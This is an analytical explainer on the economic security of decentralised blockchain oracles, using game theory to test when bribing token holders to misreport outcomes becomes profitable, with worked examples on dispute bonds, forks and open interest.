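# When Bribing Token Holders to Misreport Pays: Testing a Decentralised Oracle Against Coalitions

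## How token holders report outcomes, and what it takes to make them lie

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. It can hold money and pay it out by rules fixed in advance. For example, two people who disagree about who will win an election can each put $50 into a contract that pays the whole $100 to whoever turns out to be right, without having to trust each other or a bookmaker. But the contract's code can't establish who won the election, even after the votes are in.

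A program can verify some claims by computation alone, such as that a number is prime or that a digital signature matches a key. Williams and Peterson (2019), in *Decentralized Common Knowledge Oracles*, call these a priori claims. They distinguish these from a posteriori claims, whose truth depends on the state of the world, and point out that a contract acting on an a posteriori claim must rely on someone outside to supply it. The contract then deserves no more trust than that supplier. An oracle is a mechanism that takes a question about the world and returns an answer on which smart contracts act.

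Oracles don't have to involve voters. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares how prediction markets (exchanges for bets on future events) get their answers. A data feed can copy a price from a named source and settle a bet without human help, but it fails on any question that requires interpretation. The exchange Kalshi decides outcomes itself, which works for almost any question but requires the operator's attention on every one. It also leaves outcomes vulnerable to a mistake or bribe at a single company. A decentralised oracle lets an open group of token holders decide and relies on financial incentives to keep them honest.

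### Reporters, queriers and false outcomes

Williams and Peterson distinguish queriers from reporters. A querier, typically a betting platform, asks the question, pays a fee and relies on the result. The reporters are the token holders whom the oracle asks for the outcome. A token is a tradable digital unit that carries a vote and a proportional share of the fees, so someone who owns 1 per cent of the tokens has 1 per cent of the votes and collects 1 per cent of each fee. In the simplest oracle that Williams and Peterson describe, the tokens have no other use, so apart from speculation, their price depends on the fees that buyers expect them to earn. The main risk to a dishonest reporter is a fall in that price.

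Every question has a finite list of possible outcomes, one of which must be Invalid. For an election, the list might hold three candidates and Invalid. Reporters can also abstain, but abstention can never be the oracle's answer.

Williams and Peterson define the true outcome by what is common knowledge at the moment of the query. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone in the group knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Informally, they accept anything that a user with web access can quickly verify. If exactly one outcome on the list other than Invalid meets this standard, it is the true outcome. If none does, Invalid is the true outcome. All other outcomes on the list are false.

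An answer can therefore match the facts and still be false in this sense. Suppose two ministers sign a treaty in secret, and the oracle receives a query about it before the news is public. "Yes" is correct but counts as a false outcome, because no reporter could have checked it. UMA, a protocol whose token holders settle disputes for several applications, has a similar standard. It covers real-world events only to the extent that voters can check them independently using credible public evidence.

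People can disagree about what evidence proves even when it is public. The whitepaper *Augur* (2015), which describes a prediction market of that name, gives an example from the betting site TradeSports. In 2006 the site took bets on whether North Korea would fire a ballistic missile that landed outside its own airspace by the end of July. North Korea did so on 5 July, and the world's press reported it. But the bet's terms required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which had not come, and TradeSports paid out as if the condition had failed. A central operator could settle such a question itself, but token holders might honestly disagree about the answer.

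The problem has grown with the sums at stake. Dina (2026) reports in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* that a market on the betting platform Polymarket went into dispute in June 2026 because an interim agreement might not satisfy the word "permanent" in the terms. By Williams and Peterson's definition, the true outcome of such a question is Invalid if no reading of it is common knowledge, but someone who votes Yes may still be sincere. It makes sense to ask what it costs to buy a lie only where the truth is clear enough for a lie to be recognisable. Liu and colleagues' model likewise assumes that each disputed market has a well-defined correct outcome, which voters can find at some cost.

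### Three ways to settle an answer

Token holders can report an outcome by voting, with one vote per token and rewards for those on the winning side. UMA settles disputes this way. Stakers, who have locked up tokens in order to vote, submit secret votes for 24 hours and reveal them over the next 24. An outcome wins if it gets 65 per cent of the staked tokens. Anyone who voted against the majority, or did not vote, loses some tokens to the majority voters. The rule rewards voters for agreeing with the majority whether or not it is right, so a coalition large enough to be the majority earns a reward for lying.

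Voting on every question is slow, and most answers are uncontroversial, so an oracle can let someone stake tokens on a proposed answer and accept it unless another person objects within a set period. An objector must post a bond, which they lose if the challenge fails. Polymarket's questions go through this process. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) describes a proposer reporting the outcome to UMA, a window in which any participant can dispute it, and a vote of token holders if somebody does. Because undisputed answers are accepted, a coalition can get a false one through by paying everyone able to post the bond not to object.

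A fork is the last resort. It splits the token into one branch for each outcome, including Invalid, and each holder must choose a branch. In Augur, holders have up to 60 days to make this irreversible choice, and the outcome whose branch attracts the most tokens becomes the final answer. The whitepaper argues that nobody will want to bet on the branch chosen by those who lied, so their tokens will earn no fees and lose their value. The weak point is that a fork cannot split the outside money held in existing bets. *Against proof of stake for [zk/op]rollup leader election*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, observes that this money follows the branch with more tokens, even if that branch's outcome is false.

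Forks also burden honest people. Augur's *Forking Explained* warns holders that they will lose all their tokens if they do nothing for 60 days. Other unsettled markets have to wait until the fork ends. The procedure has been run live, and The Defiant's *Augur unveils Augur Lituus to solve prediction markets' biggest unanswered question* describes holders facing a two-month deadline to choose a branch while the dispute system was tested in public. Williams and Peterson point out a burden that outlasts any single fork. A newcomer who wants to know which tokens are still in good standing must look up the truth for every past question that went to a fork, which becomes hopeless if every question does.

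Working oracles therefore chain these procedures together. UMA starts with a proposal and ends with a vote, though by its own count 99.8 per cent of requests never reach the vote. Augur and the more elaborate of Williams and Peterson's oracles start with a proposal, allow a series of disputes that each require a larger bond, and fork once a bond passes a threshold, which in Augur is 2.5 per cent of all tokens. A proposer's honesty depends on what would happen if someone objected, and an objector's willingness to put up money depends on the final vote or fork getting the answer right.

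Disputing a false outcome does not always correct it. In March 2025 Polymarket had a market, with about $7 million in trading volume, on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. According to Liu and colleagues, someone proposed Yes although no qualifying agreement existed, someone else challenged the proposal, and the vote confirmed Yes anyway. This does not prove bribery, but it shows that a challenge protects bettors only if token holders then vote correctly. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026), a study of UMA's disputes, names two conditions under which a few holders could decide the result: concentrated voting power and low participation.

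### The test

An attack on an oracle is profitable when the gross gain exceeds the attack cost. The gross gain is everything the attackers receive if the oracle returns a false outcome, before expenses. The attack cost is the least they must pay or lose in total to bring about that outcome. Williams and Peterson note that some version of this comparison applies to every oracle, including one run by a single company, where a rational operator lies if it can steal more than lying costs.

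When several people have to cooperate, the total gain must be positive and must be divided so that each of them does at least as well as by refusing (game theorists call such a division an imputation). Side payments are usually needed because the money tends to go to people who don't bear the losses. The bettor who profits from a false result may own no tokens, while the voters who produce it may have no bet and lose value on their tokens. Others may only need to keep quiet, but they want payment for the reward they forgo. Suppose the gain is $6 million and the cost, counting all these losses and forgone rewards, is $5 million. Then $1 million is left over, and some division of the gain can satisfy everyone. If the cost is $7 million, any division leaves at least one member worse off than if they had refused, so that member has no reason to join.

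Applying the test to a particular oracle takes five steps.

1. Choose a model of the reporters. They may act alone, talk to one another without being able to commit, or sign contracts that pay for votes. The more they can promise each other, the more attacks the test must cover.
2. Measure the gain. It includes bets placed elsewhere that happen to settle on the oracle's answer, whether or not those bettors pay the reporters anything.
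3. Price each route to a false answer: a majority in the vote, the winning side of a fork, or the silence of everyone who could dispute.
4. Take the cheapest route. If silence is cheap, an expensive fork at the end of the chain gives little protection, because the attackers never reach it.
5. Work out how widely the tokens must be spread. The price of silence depends on how many separate people the coalition must pay, so a given gain implies a minimum number of them.

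The order matters mainly at the fourth step. Designers tend to advertise the most expensive route, and an attacker looks for the cheapest.

### A worked example

A hypothetical oracle has 10 million tokens that trade at $10 each, so the whole supply is worth $100 million. A coalition stands to gain $6 million if the oracle returns a false answer to one question, because it has bet on that answer. Whoever proposes an answer stakes 500 tokens ($5,000) on it. Anyone who disputes it must post a bond of 1,000 tokens ($10,000), or one ten-thousandth of the supply.

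If the challenge succeeds, the disputer gets the bond back plus a 40 per cent return of 400 tokens, or $4,000. Those tokens come out of the proposer's lost stake of 500, and the oracle destroys the other 100. Williams and Peterson explain that without this destruction, a rich troublemaker could force forks without losing tokens, by disputing every answer in turn and finishing on the true one to recover the earlier losses.

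If somebody challenges the dispute, the bond doubles to 2,000 tokens, and it doubles again with each further challenge. With Augur's threshold of 2.5 per cent, or 250,000 tokens here, the ninth dispute in a row would trigger a fork, because its bond would be 256,000 tokens.

In this example, someone who proposes a false outcome risks $5,000 for a share of $6 million, so the opening stake deters nobody who expects to succeed. The bettors' protection depends on how likely someone is to object and how likely the objection is to prevail.

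| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| T | number of tokens in existence | 10,000,000 |
| p | price of a token | $10 |
| p′ | price of a token after its owner has used it to lie | depends on the design |
| I | gross gain from a false outcome | $6,000,000 |
| b | first dispute bond, in tokens | 1,000 |
| a | return to a successful disputer, as a share of the bond | 0.4 |
| n | number of independent disputers | the quantity to find |

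Williams and Peterson write d for the opening stake and 2d for the first bond. Their b is the querier's benefit from a true answer, not the bond.

Two of the entries have no fixed value. The price p′ depends on how the oracle treats people who lied. It is close to zero if liars forfeit all future fees, and it may stay close to p if the winning majority keeps its place however it voted. The other entry, n, is the number of people or groups who act separately and are each able and ready to post the bond. One person with 50,000 tokens counts once, even though those tokens would cover fifty bonds, because a coalition needs only that person's agreement to keep all fifty from being posted.

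## Choosing a model of reporters: acting alone, talking, or bound by contract

A token holder could accept $5,000 from a coalition not to dispute a false outcome, then post the bond to dispute it anyway. Whether a bribe works therefore depends on what people can promise each other, so the first step of the test is to choose a model of the reporters.

Game theorists have several definitions of a stable outcome, which differ mainly in which group deviations they count. Honest reporting can be stable under one definition and unstable under another.

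### Acting alone

Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, assumed that players act without collaborating or communicating with one another. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one per player, in which nobody could get a higher payoff by changing only their own choice. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one, if players may choose at random between their options.

Suppose five people each hold a fifth of an oracle's tokens and vote True or False on a question. Everyone who votes with the majority gets $10, and everyone else gets nothing. Each of the five has also placed a bet that pays $6 if the oracle returns False, so together they would win $30 in bets from a false answer.

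If all five vote True, each gets $10. A holder who switches to False alone loses the vote four to one and gets nothing, so unanimous honesty is a Nash equilibrium. Unanimous lying is also a Nash equilibrium, because everyone then gets $16, and a holder who switches to True alone gets only the $6 from the bet. Showing that honesty is a Nash equilibrium therefore shows only that no holder gains by lying alone.

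### Talking without commitment

If the holders can talk, three of them can agree to vote False together and get $16 each instead of $10. *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I* (Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston, 1987) studies settings like this, where players can discuss their strategies freely but can't make binding commitments. Any meaningful agreement must then be self-enforcing, meaning that the people who made it want to keep it. The paper points out that a Nash equilibrium can fail this standard, because a group may have a plausible plan to deviate from it together.

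Their definition, which Moreno and Wooders (1996), in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, set out formally, builds up from small games to large ones:

- In a game with one player, a choice is coalition-proof if it gives that player the highest available payoff.
- In a larger game, fix the choices of some players and look at the smaller game left for the rest. A set of choices is self-enforcing if it is coalition-proof in every smaller game that can arise this way.
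- A self-enforcing set of choices is a coalition-proof Nash equilibrium if no other self-enforcing set gives every player more.

Moreno and Wooders prove that a set of choices is coalition-proof exactly when no group has a self-enforcing deviation that makes all its members better off. A group's deviation is self-enforcing if no smaller group of its members would gain from a further self-enforcing deviation.

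The three holders' plan to lie qualifies. Nobody can get more than $16 in this game, so none of the three would gain by going back on the plan. They can therefore upset honest voting just by talking to each other, which means it is not coalition-proof here.

Now suppose a True vote is worth $10 whichever answer wins, as it might be if queriers later stopped paying holders who had lied. The five holders have no bets, but an outside bettor stands to gain $60 from a false answer and offers three of them $12 each to vote False. On paper, all four come out ahead, since the three holders get $12 instead of $10 and the bettor keeps $24.

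Without a contract, this deal fails. If the bettor pays before the vote, a holder can take the $12, vote True and collect another $10. If the bettor promises to pay afterwards, they can keep the $36 instead, and the holders know that. Voting True is better for each holder whatever anyone else does, and paying nothing is better for the bettor. Eliminating the inferior options leaves a single outcome, five honest votes and no bribe. By a general result of Moreno and Wooders, a single outcome left by such elimination is the only coalition-proof equilibrium.

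The deal works if a smart contract enforces it. The bettor deposits $36, and the contract pays $12 to each of the three whose recorded vote is False. The bettor can't hold back the money, so each now gets $12 for lying and $10 for honesty.

### Counting every joint deviation

Aumann (1959) introduced strong equilibrium, an older and more demanding idea, in *Acceptable points in general cooperative n-person games*. *Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information* (Aumann, 1960) restates it as requiring that no coalition can raise the payoff of all its members by changing strategies while everyone else plays as before. The requirement applies whether or not the members would stick to the new plan.

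Moreno and Wooders consider strong equilibrium too demanding, citing the Prisoner's Dilemma. In their version, two players get 1 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other loses 1. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, but it isn't a strong one, since both players would gain by switching to cooperation together. Moreno and Wooders argue that this shouldn't rule out mutual defection, because either player would then immediately defect to get 2.

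The bettor and the three bribed holders all gain from their joint plan, so honest voting is not a strong equilibrium, even though they would not keep to the plan without a contract. The objection that strong equilibrium counts such unstable plans is sound when people have only each other's word. But on a blockchain, a program can hold them to the plan, so strong equilibrium is the better guide there.

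### Contracts and side payments

Nash described a cooperative game as one in which players can communicate and form coalitions "which will be enforced by an umpire". A smart contract can enforce such coalitions. Williams and Peterson use a cooperative model that also lets coalition members pay one another in money worth the same to everyone.

Even a test for strong equilibrium can miss attacks that use side payments. In the earlier game that pays $10 for voting with the majority, suppose only one holder has a bet, worth $30 if the answer is False. That holder needs two others to lie too. They would get $10 either way, so no joint deviation makes all three strictly better off, and honest voting is a strong equilibrium. If the holder with the bet can pay the other two $1 each, all three gain. Nash noted that such payments can also be modelled as moves in the game, in which case the test would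 detect this attack.

The table shows whether honest voting survives each test. Its last row repeats the outside bettor's game with a gain of only $27.

| Payoffs | Nash | Coalition-proof | Strong | Contracts and side payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 for voting with the majority; all five holders have bets worth $6 | Yes | No | No | No |
| $10 for a True vote; an outsider gains $60 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
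| $10 for voting with the majority; one holder has a bet worth $30 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| $10 for a True vote; an outsider gains $27 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### The case against Schelling points

Many oracle designs pay voters for agreeing with one another and rely on the truth being a Schelling point, an answer people settle on without communicating because it stands out and each expects the others to choose it. For example, strangers who win a prize only if they all name the same number might all say 1. Voters who can't consult each other might likewise all report what happened, because it is the one answer they can expect everybody else to know.

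Williams and Peterson object that this idea comes from two kinds of game, one where players can't communicate fully before they choose and one where they bargain but can't make binding agreements. They argue that token holders can talk on Reddit, on Twitter or by email, and can make binding agreements through smart contracts. They conclude that nobody has shown the idea to apply to blockchain oracles.

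This argument leaves us with one less reason to be confident in honest reporting, but it doesn't show that voters who can talk will lie. If the five holders had no bets, each would get $10 whether they all reported honestly or all lied, so talking would give them no reason to prefer the lie. Talking becomes dangerous when they have an outside gain from lying, because they can then coordinate on the answer that pays more.

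A 2014 Ethereum Blog post supporting such schemes compares them with a system in which participants vote on the order of transactions and earn a reward for backing the winning side. It describes the system as safe provided that at least 51 per cent of the network is not colluding. An analysis of an oracle, though, still has to establish whether that many holders will refuse to collude. Williams and Peterson also thought these designs unlikely to succeed in practice, yet UMA uses one to settle Polymarket's disputes. An oracle can evidently operate for years despite the risk of collusion if the gains are small or conspiracies are hard to organise.

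### Adding up gains and losses

The cooperative test requires only a coalition's total gain and total cost, not a prediction of how its members would bargain. Let I be the gross gain, as before, and let m be the number of members.

1. The members have at most I to divide. If member i receives the share xᵢ, the shares add up to no more than I.
2. Joining costs member i an amount cᵢ. This is what they would get by refusing, minus what they get by joining before any share of the gain.
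3. Nobody joins for less than that, so xᵢ must be at least cᵢ. The division is then individually rational for member i.
4. If this holds for every member, the shares add up to at least C, the sum of all the cᵢ.
5. If C is greater than I, the shares would have to total at least C and at most I, which is impossible, so no imputation exists.

Williams and Peterson use what they call the pigeonhole principle for the last step, and conclude that any imputation must result in a true answer. The argument has to cover every coalition that could produce a false answer, so C should be the attack cost, which is the cost of the cheapest such coalition.

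In the outside bettor's game, False needs three votes and each of those votes costs its holder $10, so C is $30. With a gain of $27, the bettor can pay the three holders at most $9 each on average, so at least one of them would do better by refusing.

If I is greater than C, a division that satisfies everyone is easy to write down. Pay each member their cost plus an equal part of the surplus:

xᵢ = cᵢ + (I − C)/m

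A gain of $60 leaves a surplus of $30 to divide among four members, including the bettor, whose own cost is zero. Each holder gets $17.50 and the bettor keeps $7.50. A bettor who bargains well would pay much less, but any payment above $10 leaves a holder better off than refusing.

Williams and Peterson assume that people maximise their expected payoff, are indifferent to risk, have no budget limit, and can communicate and contract at no cost. In reality, the bettor has to find three willing holders, write a contract they trust, and deposit the bribes before the bet pays out. If this costs more than the $30 surplus, the attack fails even though I is greater than C.

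Obstacles like these can only make an attack harder, so they don't weaken the finding that no coalition can profit when C exceeds I. Dropping the assumption of full information could weaken it, because mistaken beliefs can make an attack easier as well as harder. Take the $27 gain again, and suppose one of the three holders wrongly believes that lying will cost them $5 instead of $10. The three would then accept a little over $25 in total, and the bettor would pay it. The attack goes ahead because each member expects to profit, although they lose money as a group.

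Assuming unlimited funds is a cautious way to model attackers, but it overstates defenders' ability to challenge reports, since a holder who can't afford the bond can't dispute them.

### What a refuser would get

The hardest number to get right is what a coalition member would receive by refusing the deal. Williams and Peterson use individual rationality in two settings. The first is the decision to use the oracle at all, where the alternative is to stay away and get nothing. Reporters receive a share of the fee, and the querier comes out ahead if a true answer is worth more than the fee. The second is the decision to join a coalition, where the alternative is better because a member can refuse the bribe and keep earning honest rewards.

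In the hypothetical oracle with 10 million tokens, a successful disputer earns $4,000. If a coalition has paid all the other potential disputers to stay silent, a holder who refuses would be the only one left to post the bond and would collect the whole reward, so they won't accept less than $4,000 for their silence. An analyst who assumed that somebody else would dispute anyway would put the refuser's payoff at zero and conclude that the coalition could buy silence for almost nothing.

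The bribe a holder will accept also depends on whether refusing would stop the attack. Suppose a false answer takes $8 off the value of every holder's tokens, however they voted, and casting a false vote has no other cost. If a briber approaches exactly three of the five holders, each of them is pivotal, because refusing would prevent the false answer and save that holder $8. The three together therefore want at least $24. If the briber approaches four, no single refusal changes the result. Each of the four expects to lose the $8 anyway and would lie for $1, so buying four votes can cost $4, while buying three costs at least $24.

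Newman's *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* identifies the same effect among miners, the computer operators who order transactions on some blockchains. An earlier analysis had bounded the cost of bribing miners by what they would expect to lose if the attack succeeded. Newman shows that this bound is loose, because a miner's decision to take part may barely change the chance of success and most of the harm from a successful attack falls on others. A token holder's loss therefore adds to the cost of an attack only to the extent that it depends on that holder's own choice. This is a reason for oracles to penalise individual liars rather than rely on a general fall in the token's price.

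The refuser's payoff also depends on how outsiders react. Strong equilibrium holds their behaviour fixed. Aumann also studied acceptable points, where a coalition's deviation counts only if the other players can't prevent its members from all gaining. Holding behaviour fixed is reasonable for a single secret vote, since nobody sees the lie in time to respond, but it is a poor assumption for a series of disputes, where honest holders see each move and can respond with a larger bond.

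### Two meanings of "coalition-proof"

Under the 1987 definition, a coalition-proof oracle only has to withstand plans that the group's members would stick to without enforcement. This is weaker than the ordinary sense of the term, which suggests that no group can profit by corrupting the oracle. In the game with the $60 gain, honest voting meets the definition, but a bettor can use a smart contract to buy a false answer and keep $24.

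The analysis of a blockchain oracle must therefore show that no coalition can profit, even when its members can sign binding contracts and pay one another. This is a stronger claim than that honest reporting is a coalition-proof Nash equilibrium. In the cooperative model, it means that the attack cost exceeds the gross gain for every question. Williams and Peterson call a result of this kind "secure against collusion", which is a clearer name.

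The 1987 concept also has the practical drawback that it gives no prediction for some payoffs, whereas comparing total cost with total gain always gives an answer. Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, but Moreno and Wooders describe a three-player game with no coalition-proof equilibrium. Whichever equilibrium the players start from, the player with the lowest payoff can find a partner, and the two can leave it on terms that neither would break.

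### When a weaker model is reasonable

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded Ethereum, deliberately applies a double standard that is a useful rule for choosing a model. He assumes that hostile participants all collude, but that an honest participant is never pivotal and so has no selfish reason to protect the system beyond the rewards it pays. He explained this in a comment on DanielVarga (2015), in *[LINK] The P + epsilon Attack (Precommitment in cryptoeconomics)*, which described a bribe that a briber promises by contract but doesn't have to pay if it works.

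The cooperative test is the right standard for declaring an oracle safe, but it doesn't predict how often attacks will happen. An oracle that fails the test may survive because conspiracies are difficult in practice, and anyone relying on such an oracle should know which difficulties protect it.

Paying people to falsify the result of a bet may be fraud, and a court is unlikely to enforce such a deal. A smart contract can enforce it without a court, but it leaves a public record, which matters more to holders whose identities are known than to anonymous ones.

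A company that holds tokens openly and has other business to lose might reject a bribe larger than its loss on the tokens. The analyst can add that lost business to the company's cost of joining, but only with some evidence of how much it would lose. Reputation can also help attackers. A post on the Ethereum Blog (2015) notes that a briber can make a credible promise by putting its reputation at stake or by using a trusted escrow provider, a third party that holds the money. Binding deals were therefore possible before smart contracts existed.

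Distrust can keep conspirators from acting together. Suppose three of the five holders agree to split a $60 gain equally, for $20 each. The two left out can offer one of the three $25 to join them instead, which gives someone a reason to make a counter-offer. Buterin (2020) argues in *Coordination, good and bad* that games decided by a majority are often unstable because new coalitions can keep forming to take the reward. Holders who expect to be left out may never join a coalition. But this instability affects who gets the money more than whether the oracle lies, since each rival group profits from the same false answer. Once one group can bind its members by contract, it can hold together long enough to report that answer, and the bettors lose.

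A contract can't pay for a vote it can't observe. If votes stayed secret permanently, a holder could take a bribe and still vote honestly, and the 1987 concept would describe the situation well. But UMA's votes are secret for only 24 hours, so a contract can wait for the reveal and then pay.

Even permanent secrecy can't stop every bribe, because a contract can pay according to the oracle's answer. Suppose it pays three of the five holders $12 each if the answer is False, while a True vote still earns $10. If the other two holders are honest, all three must lie for the attack to work. Each then gets $12 by lying and $10 by voting True, so none gains by breaking the deal. Bribing a fourth holder undermines the deal, since any one of the four could vote True, still see False win and collect $22. Secrecy therefore protects an oracle with thousands of small holders much better than one where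 three large holders can decide the vote.

The attacker may not need a separate bribery contract, because a bet on False pays out automatically if the oracle returns False. An attacker who holds such a bet can give token holders a share of it instead of cash.

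## Measuring what a coalition gains from a false outcome

A coalition's gain usually comes mainly from the bet that the attacker shares with token holders. *Ghost-Filled Orders* (2026) describes how anyone on Polymarket can exchange $1 of collateral for one Yes share and one No share, or exchange the pair back for $1. When the question settles, the winning share pays $1 and the other pays nothing. Liu and colleagues point out that losing shares may trade near zero once the true outcome is clear. An attacker can then buy them, corrupt the vote and redeem them for $1 each.

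### Adding up the members' benefits

For each question, Williams and Peterson add up everything each reporter would receive because the answer was false, then sum these amounts over all the reporters. They count bets on the platform that asked the question, as well as side bets and derivatives (contracts whose value depends on another asset or event), in whatever currency these pay.

The sum should also include coalition members who own no tokens. Liu and colleagues allow for this by letting voters hold bets themselves or receive money from an outside trader who holds them.

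Each member's gain is what they would have after a false answer minus what they would have after a true one. If the truth is Yes, a member with 100,000 No shares gains $100,000 from a false answer, whether the shares cost 2 cents or 60 cents each, because that money is already spent. Shares the member still has to buy are different, because calling off the attack would save their price. The analyst can subtract that price from the gain or add it to the attack cost, but shouldn't do both.

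Payments between members cancel out. If a second member holds 30,000 Yes shares, a false No costs that person $30,000, so the two together gain only $70,000. The coalition can gain only what it takes from outsiders. (A member who has bet on a fall in the token's price also gains, but that is easier to count alongside the liars' losses on their tokens.)

### Native and parasitic open interest

An analyst rarely knows who belongs to a coalition or what they hold, so it is safer to work with a ceiling. Williams and Peterson use open interest, the money held in unsettled bets, as the most that reporters could gain by lying. *Augur* divides it into two parts. Native open interest, Iₐ, is the money held in all unsettled Augur markets, including outside markets that pay fees to Augur's reporters. Parasitic open interest, Iₚ, is the money in markets that settle on Augur's answers without paying those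 fees. The maximum gross gain is

I = Iₐ + Iₚ

For example, a website could take bets on an election and pay out according to Augur's answer. Augur's contracts would have no record of those bets, but a coalition could win them with the same false answer.

Parasitic exposure can also come from other kinds of contract. *Resolution-Aware Perpetual Futures on Binary Prediction Markets* (2026) studies leveraged contracts that track Polymarket prices and have no fixed expiry date. It also describes loans secured by outcome shares. A coalition member could turn $1 into a Yes share and a No share, borrow 90 cents against the Yes share and keep the No share. If the oracle falsely returns No, the member collects $1 and has no reason to repay the loan. The lender then holds a worthless Yes share, and the coalition gains 90 cents.

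The face value of a leveraged contract can greatly exceed what a winner could collect. A trader with a $1 million position may have deposited only $100,000. If the trader can't pay more, the winner can collect only that deposit and whatever reserve the exchange keeps for such losses. The analyst should count the deposit and available reserve instead of the $1 million.

Augur can measure its native open interest, but nobody can measure the parasitic part, because private or offline bets may exist in any number and size. *Augur* concludes that nobody can be objectively certain the oracle is secure against rational attackers. An analyst can only assume a limit on parasitic open interest and work out the consequences.

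Parasites can also make an attack cheaper. They have no reporters to pay, so they can charge bettors less and draw business away from Augur. This reduces reporters' fees, which lowers the price of the tokens that a liar would put at risk. Augur's main defence is to keep its own fees low. The later edition of *Augur* reported no significant parasitic interest at the time of writing.

Williams and Peterson conjecture but don't prove that the parasite problem can't be solved for any public oracle, centralised or decentralised. An oracle's answer has to reach the people whose bets it settles, and anyone who has it can use it to settle another bet. Even if a company decides outcomes itself, two strangers can bet on what it will announce, and one of them can bribe an employee.

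UMA tries to add up what an attacker could gain from every contract that uses its vote, but it can't count contracts that haven't registered. UMA's *Known Issues* sketches a way to hide the answer from those contracts. In its example, Alice and Bob have a contract holding $100, and the true answer would give each of them $50. Before the vote, Alice's friend Charlie adds $50 and secretly marks it for her. The voters learn this privately and approve payments of $100 to Alice and $50 to Bob. An unregistered contract that reads the payments would infer that Alice was owed two-thirds of the money instead of half.

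UMA warns that the private proofs this requires are costly and could let someone overload the voting system. Voters would still know the real answer, so a parasite could buy it from one of them, although it would have to trust that voter. Hiding the answer might stop parasites from settling automatically, but it wouldn't stop every private bet.

### Questions that one majority could decide together

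The number of questions to include in the sum depends on how the coalition attacks. A coalition that pays everyone to leave one false proposal undisputed gains only from bets on that question. Winning a fork can bring in much more. In Augur, other unsettled markets can move only to the winning branch, and an attacker who holds most of the tokens there can then decide the outcomes of all those markets. This is why Augur's definition of native open interest covers every unsettled market.

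The same applies to a vote if one group of tokens can decide several questions. Liu and colleagues add up the possible gains from every market a coalition corrupts, but count each voter's stake as lost at most once. Checking one question at a time can therefore miss a profitable attack. Suppose four questions offer a gain of $3 million each, and the majority that could falsify all of them would lose $10 million in total. Each question looks safe by itself, but falsifying all four would gain $12 million, which is more than the majority would lose.

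In the hypothetical oracle with 10 million tokens, let the question under attack be the only one still unsettled, with $4 million of bets on the platform. *Augur* allows for parasitic open interest of up to half the native amount, which adds $2 million here. The gross gain is then

I = $4 million + $2 million = $6 million

The second figure is an assumption, because nobody can observe the size of parasitic bets. If they matched native bets, the gain would be $8 million, and an oracle that looked safe because it cost $7 million to attack would be unsafe.

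### From open interest to collectable profit

The $6 million is an upper bound because it assumes the coalition holds every share of the false outcome. A footnote in *Augur* makes the same point about taking all the money in its markets. In practice, a coalition has to get the shares from somebody, and the price rises as it buys.

Take the $4 million held on the platform in the example. It backs 4 million Yes shares and 4 million No shares. The truth is Yes, and No shares trade at 2 cents. If the coalition could buy them all at that price, it would spend $80,000 and make a profit of $3.92 million before paying for the attack. But some holders will want more than 2 cents, and others won't sell at all. The offers might look like this:

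| Asking price | No shares on offer | Cost of buying them | Profit if the oracle returns No |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cents | 500,000 | $10,000 | $490,000 |
| 5 cents | 500,000 | $25,000 | $475,000 |
| 20 cents | 1,000,000 | $200,000 | $800,000 |
| 50 cents | 1,000,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Not for sale | 1,000,000 | – | – |
| Total bought | 3,000,000 | $735,000 | $2,265,000 |

The coalition makes about 57 per cent of the $4 million. If corrupting the oracle costs $2.5 million, a coalition buying at these prices would lose $235,000, even though comparing that cost with open interest suggests a profitable attack.

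Heavy buying of a losing outcome, such as No, suggests that somebody expects a false answer, so sellers have good reason to raise their prices. A risk-neutral holder who sees a 30 per cent chance of a false answer won't sell a No share for less than 30 cents. Similarly, a coalition that thinks its attack has an 80 per cent chance of success expects to lose money on any share that costs more than 80 cents.

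The coalition can also create No shares by exchanging $1 for a Yes share and a No share, then selling the Yes share for 98 cents. It doesn't need anyone to sell it No shares, only buyers for Yes, such as traders who want a 2-cent return on an apparently certain result. Each new pair adds $1 to open interest, so an analyst who measured open interest when the false outcome was proposed could underestimate the gain. The relevant figure is open interest at settlement, because Augur's shares remain tradable until then, even during a fork.

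Holders who refuse to sell their shares could join the coalition, which would bring its gain closer to the full $4 million. But a false answer pays them whether or not they help, so each would rather let others pay the bribes, unless the attack would fail without their contribution.

Open interest overstates a coalition's gain when many people hold the losing shares and won't sell them cheaply. The same is true when traders hold both Yes and No, because a false answer moves no money to or from someone with equal numbers of each. The gain also depends on which false outcome the coalition reports. Under the rules in the earlier edition of *Augur*, an Invalid answer divides the money equally between the outcomes, so a No share bought for 2 cents would pay 50 cents, and Yes holders would lose only half of what a true answer would have paid them.

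The bound is much closer to the coalition's actual gain if a few large bettors already own most of the losing side. They don't have to buy anything or alert any sellers, and the false answer would recover bets they have already lost. Anyone declaring an oracle safe should therefore use the full open interest, even if a smaller figure better describes what a newly formed coalition could collect.

*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) examines a five-minute Polymarket contract that settled on a price feed, where traders profited from manipulated settlements without bribing voters. Trading on Binance surged in the last seconds before settlement, and the traders who gained made $8.2 million in the manipulated rounds while breaking even in the others. Signs of manipulation largely disappeared after Polymarket switched in August 2026 from settling on a single price to settling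 on an average over time.

### When the querier joins the coalition

Williams and Peterson also consider a coalition that includes the querier. In their model, the querier pays a fee φ whatever happens, receives a benefit b from a true answer, and loses whatever the reporters gain from a false one. The payoffs, before any fall in the value of the liars' tokens, are:

| Answer | Reporters | Querier | Together |
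|---|---|---|---|
| True | φ | b − φ | b |
| False | φ + I | −φ − I | 0 |

The fee and the gain from lying both cancel. Since b is positive, the coalition does best with a true answer. This works if the querier's own money is at stake. A company that has promised a $6 million prize gains nothing by conspiring with the winner to pay it wrongly, because the money only moves from one coalition member to another.

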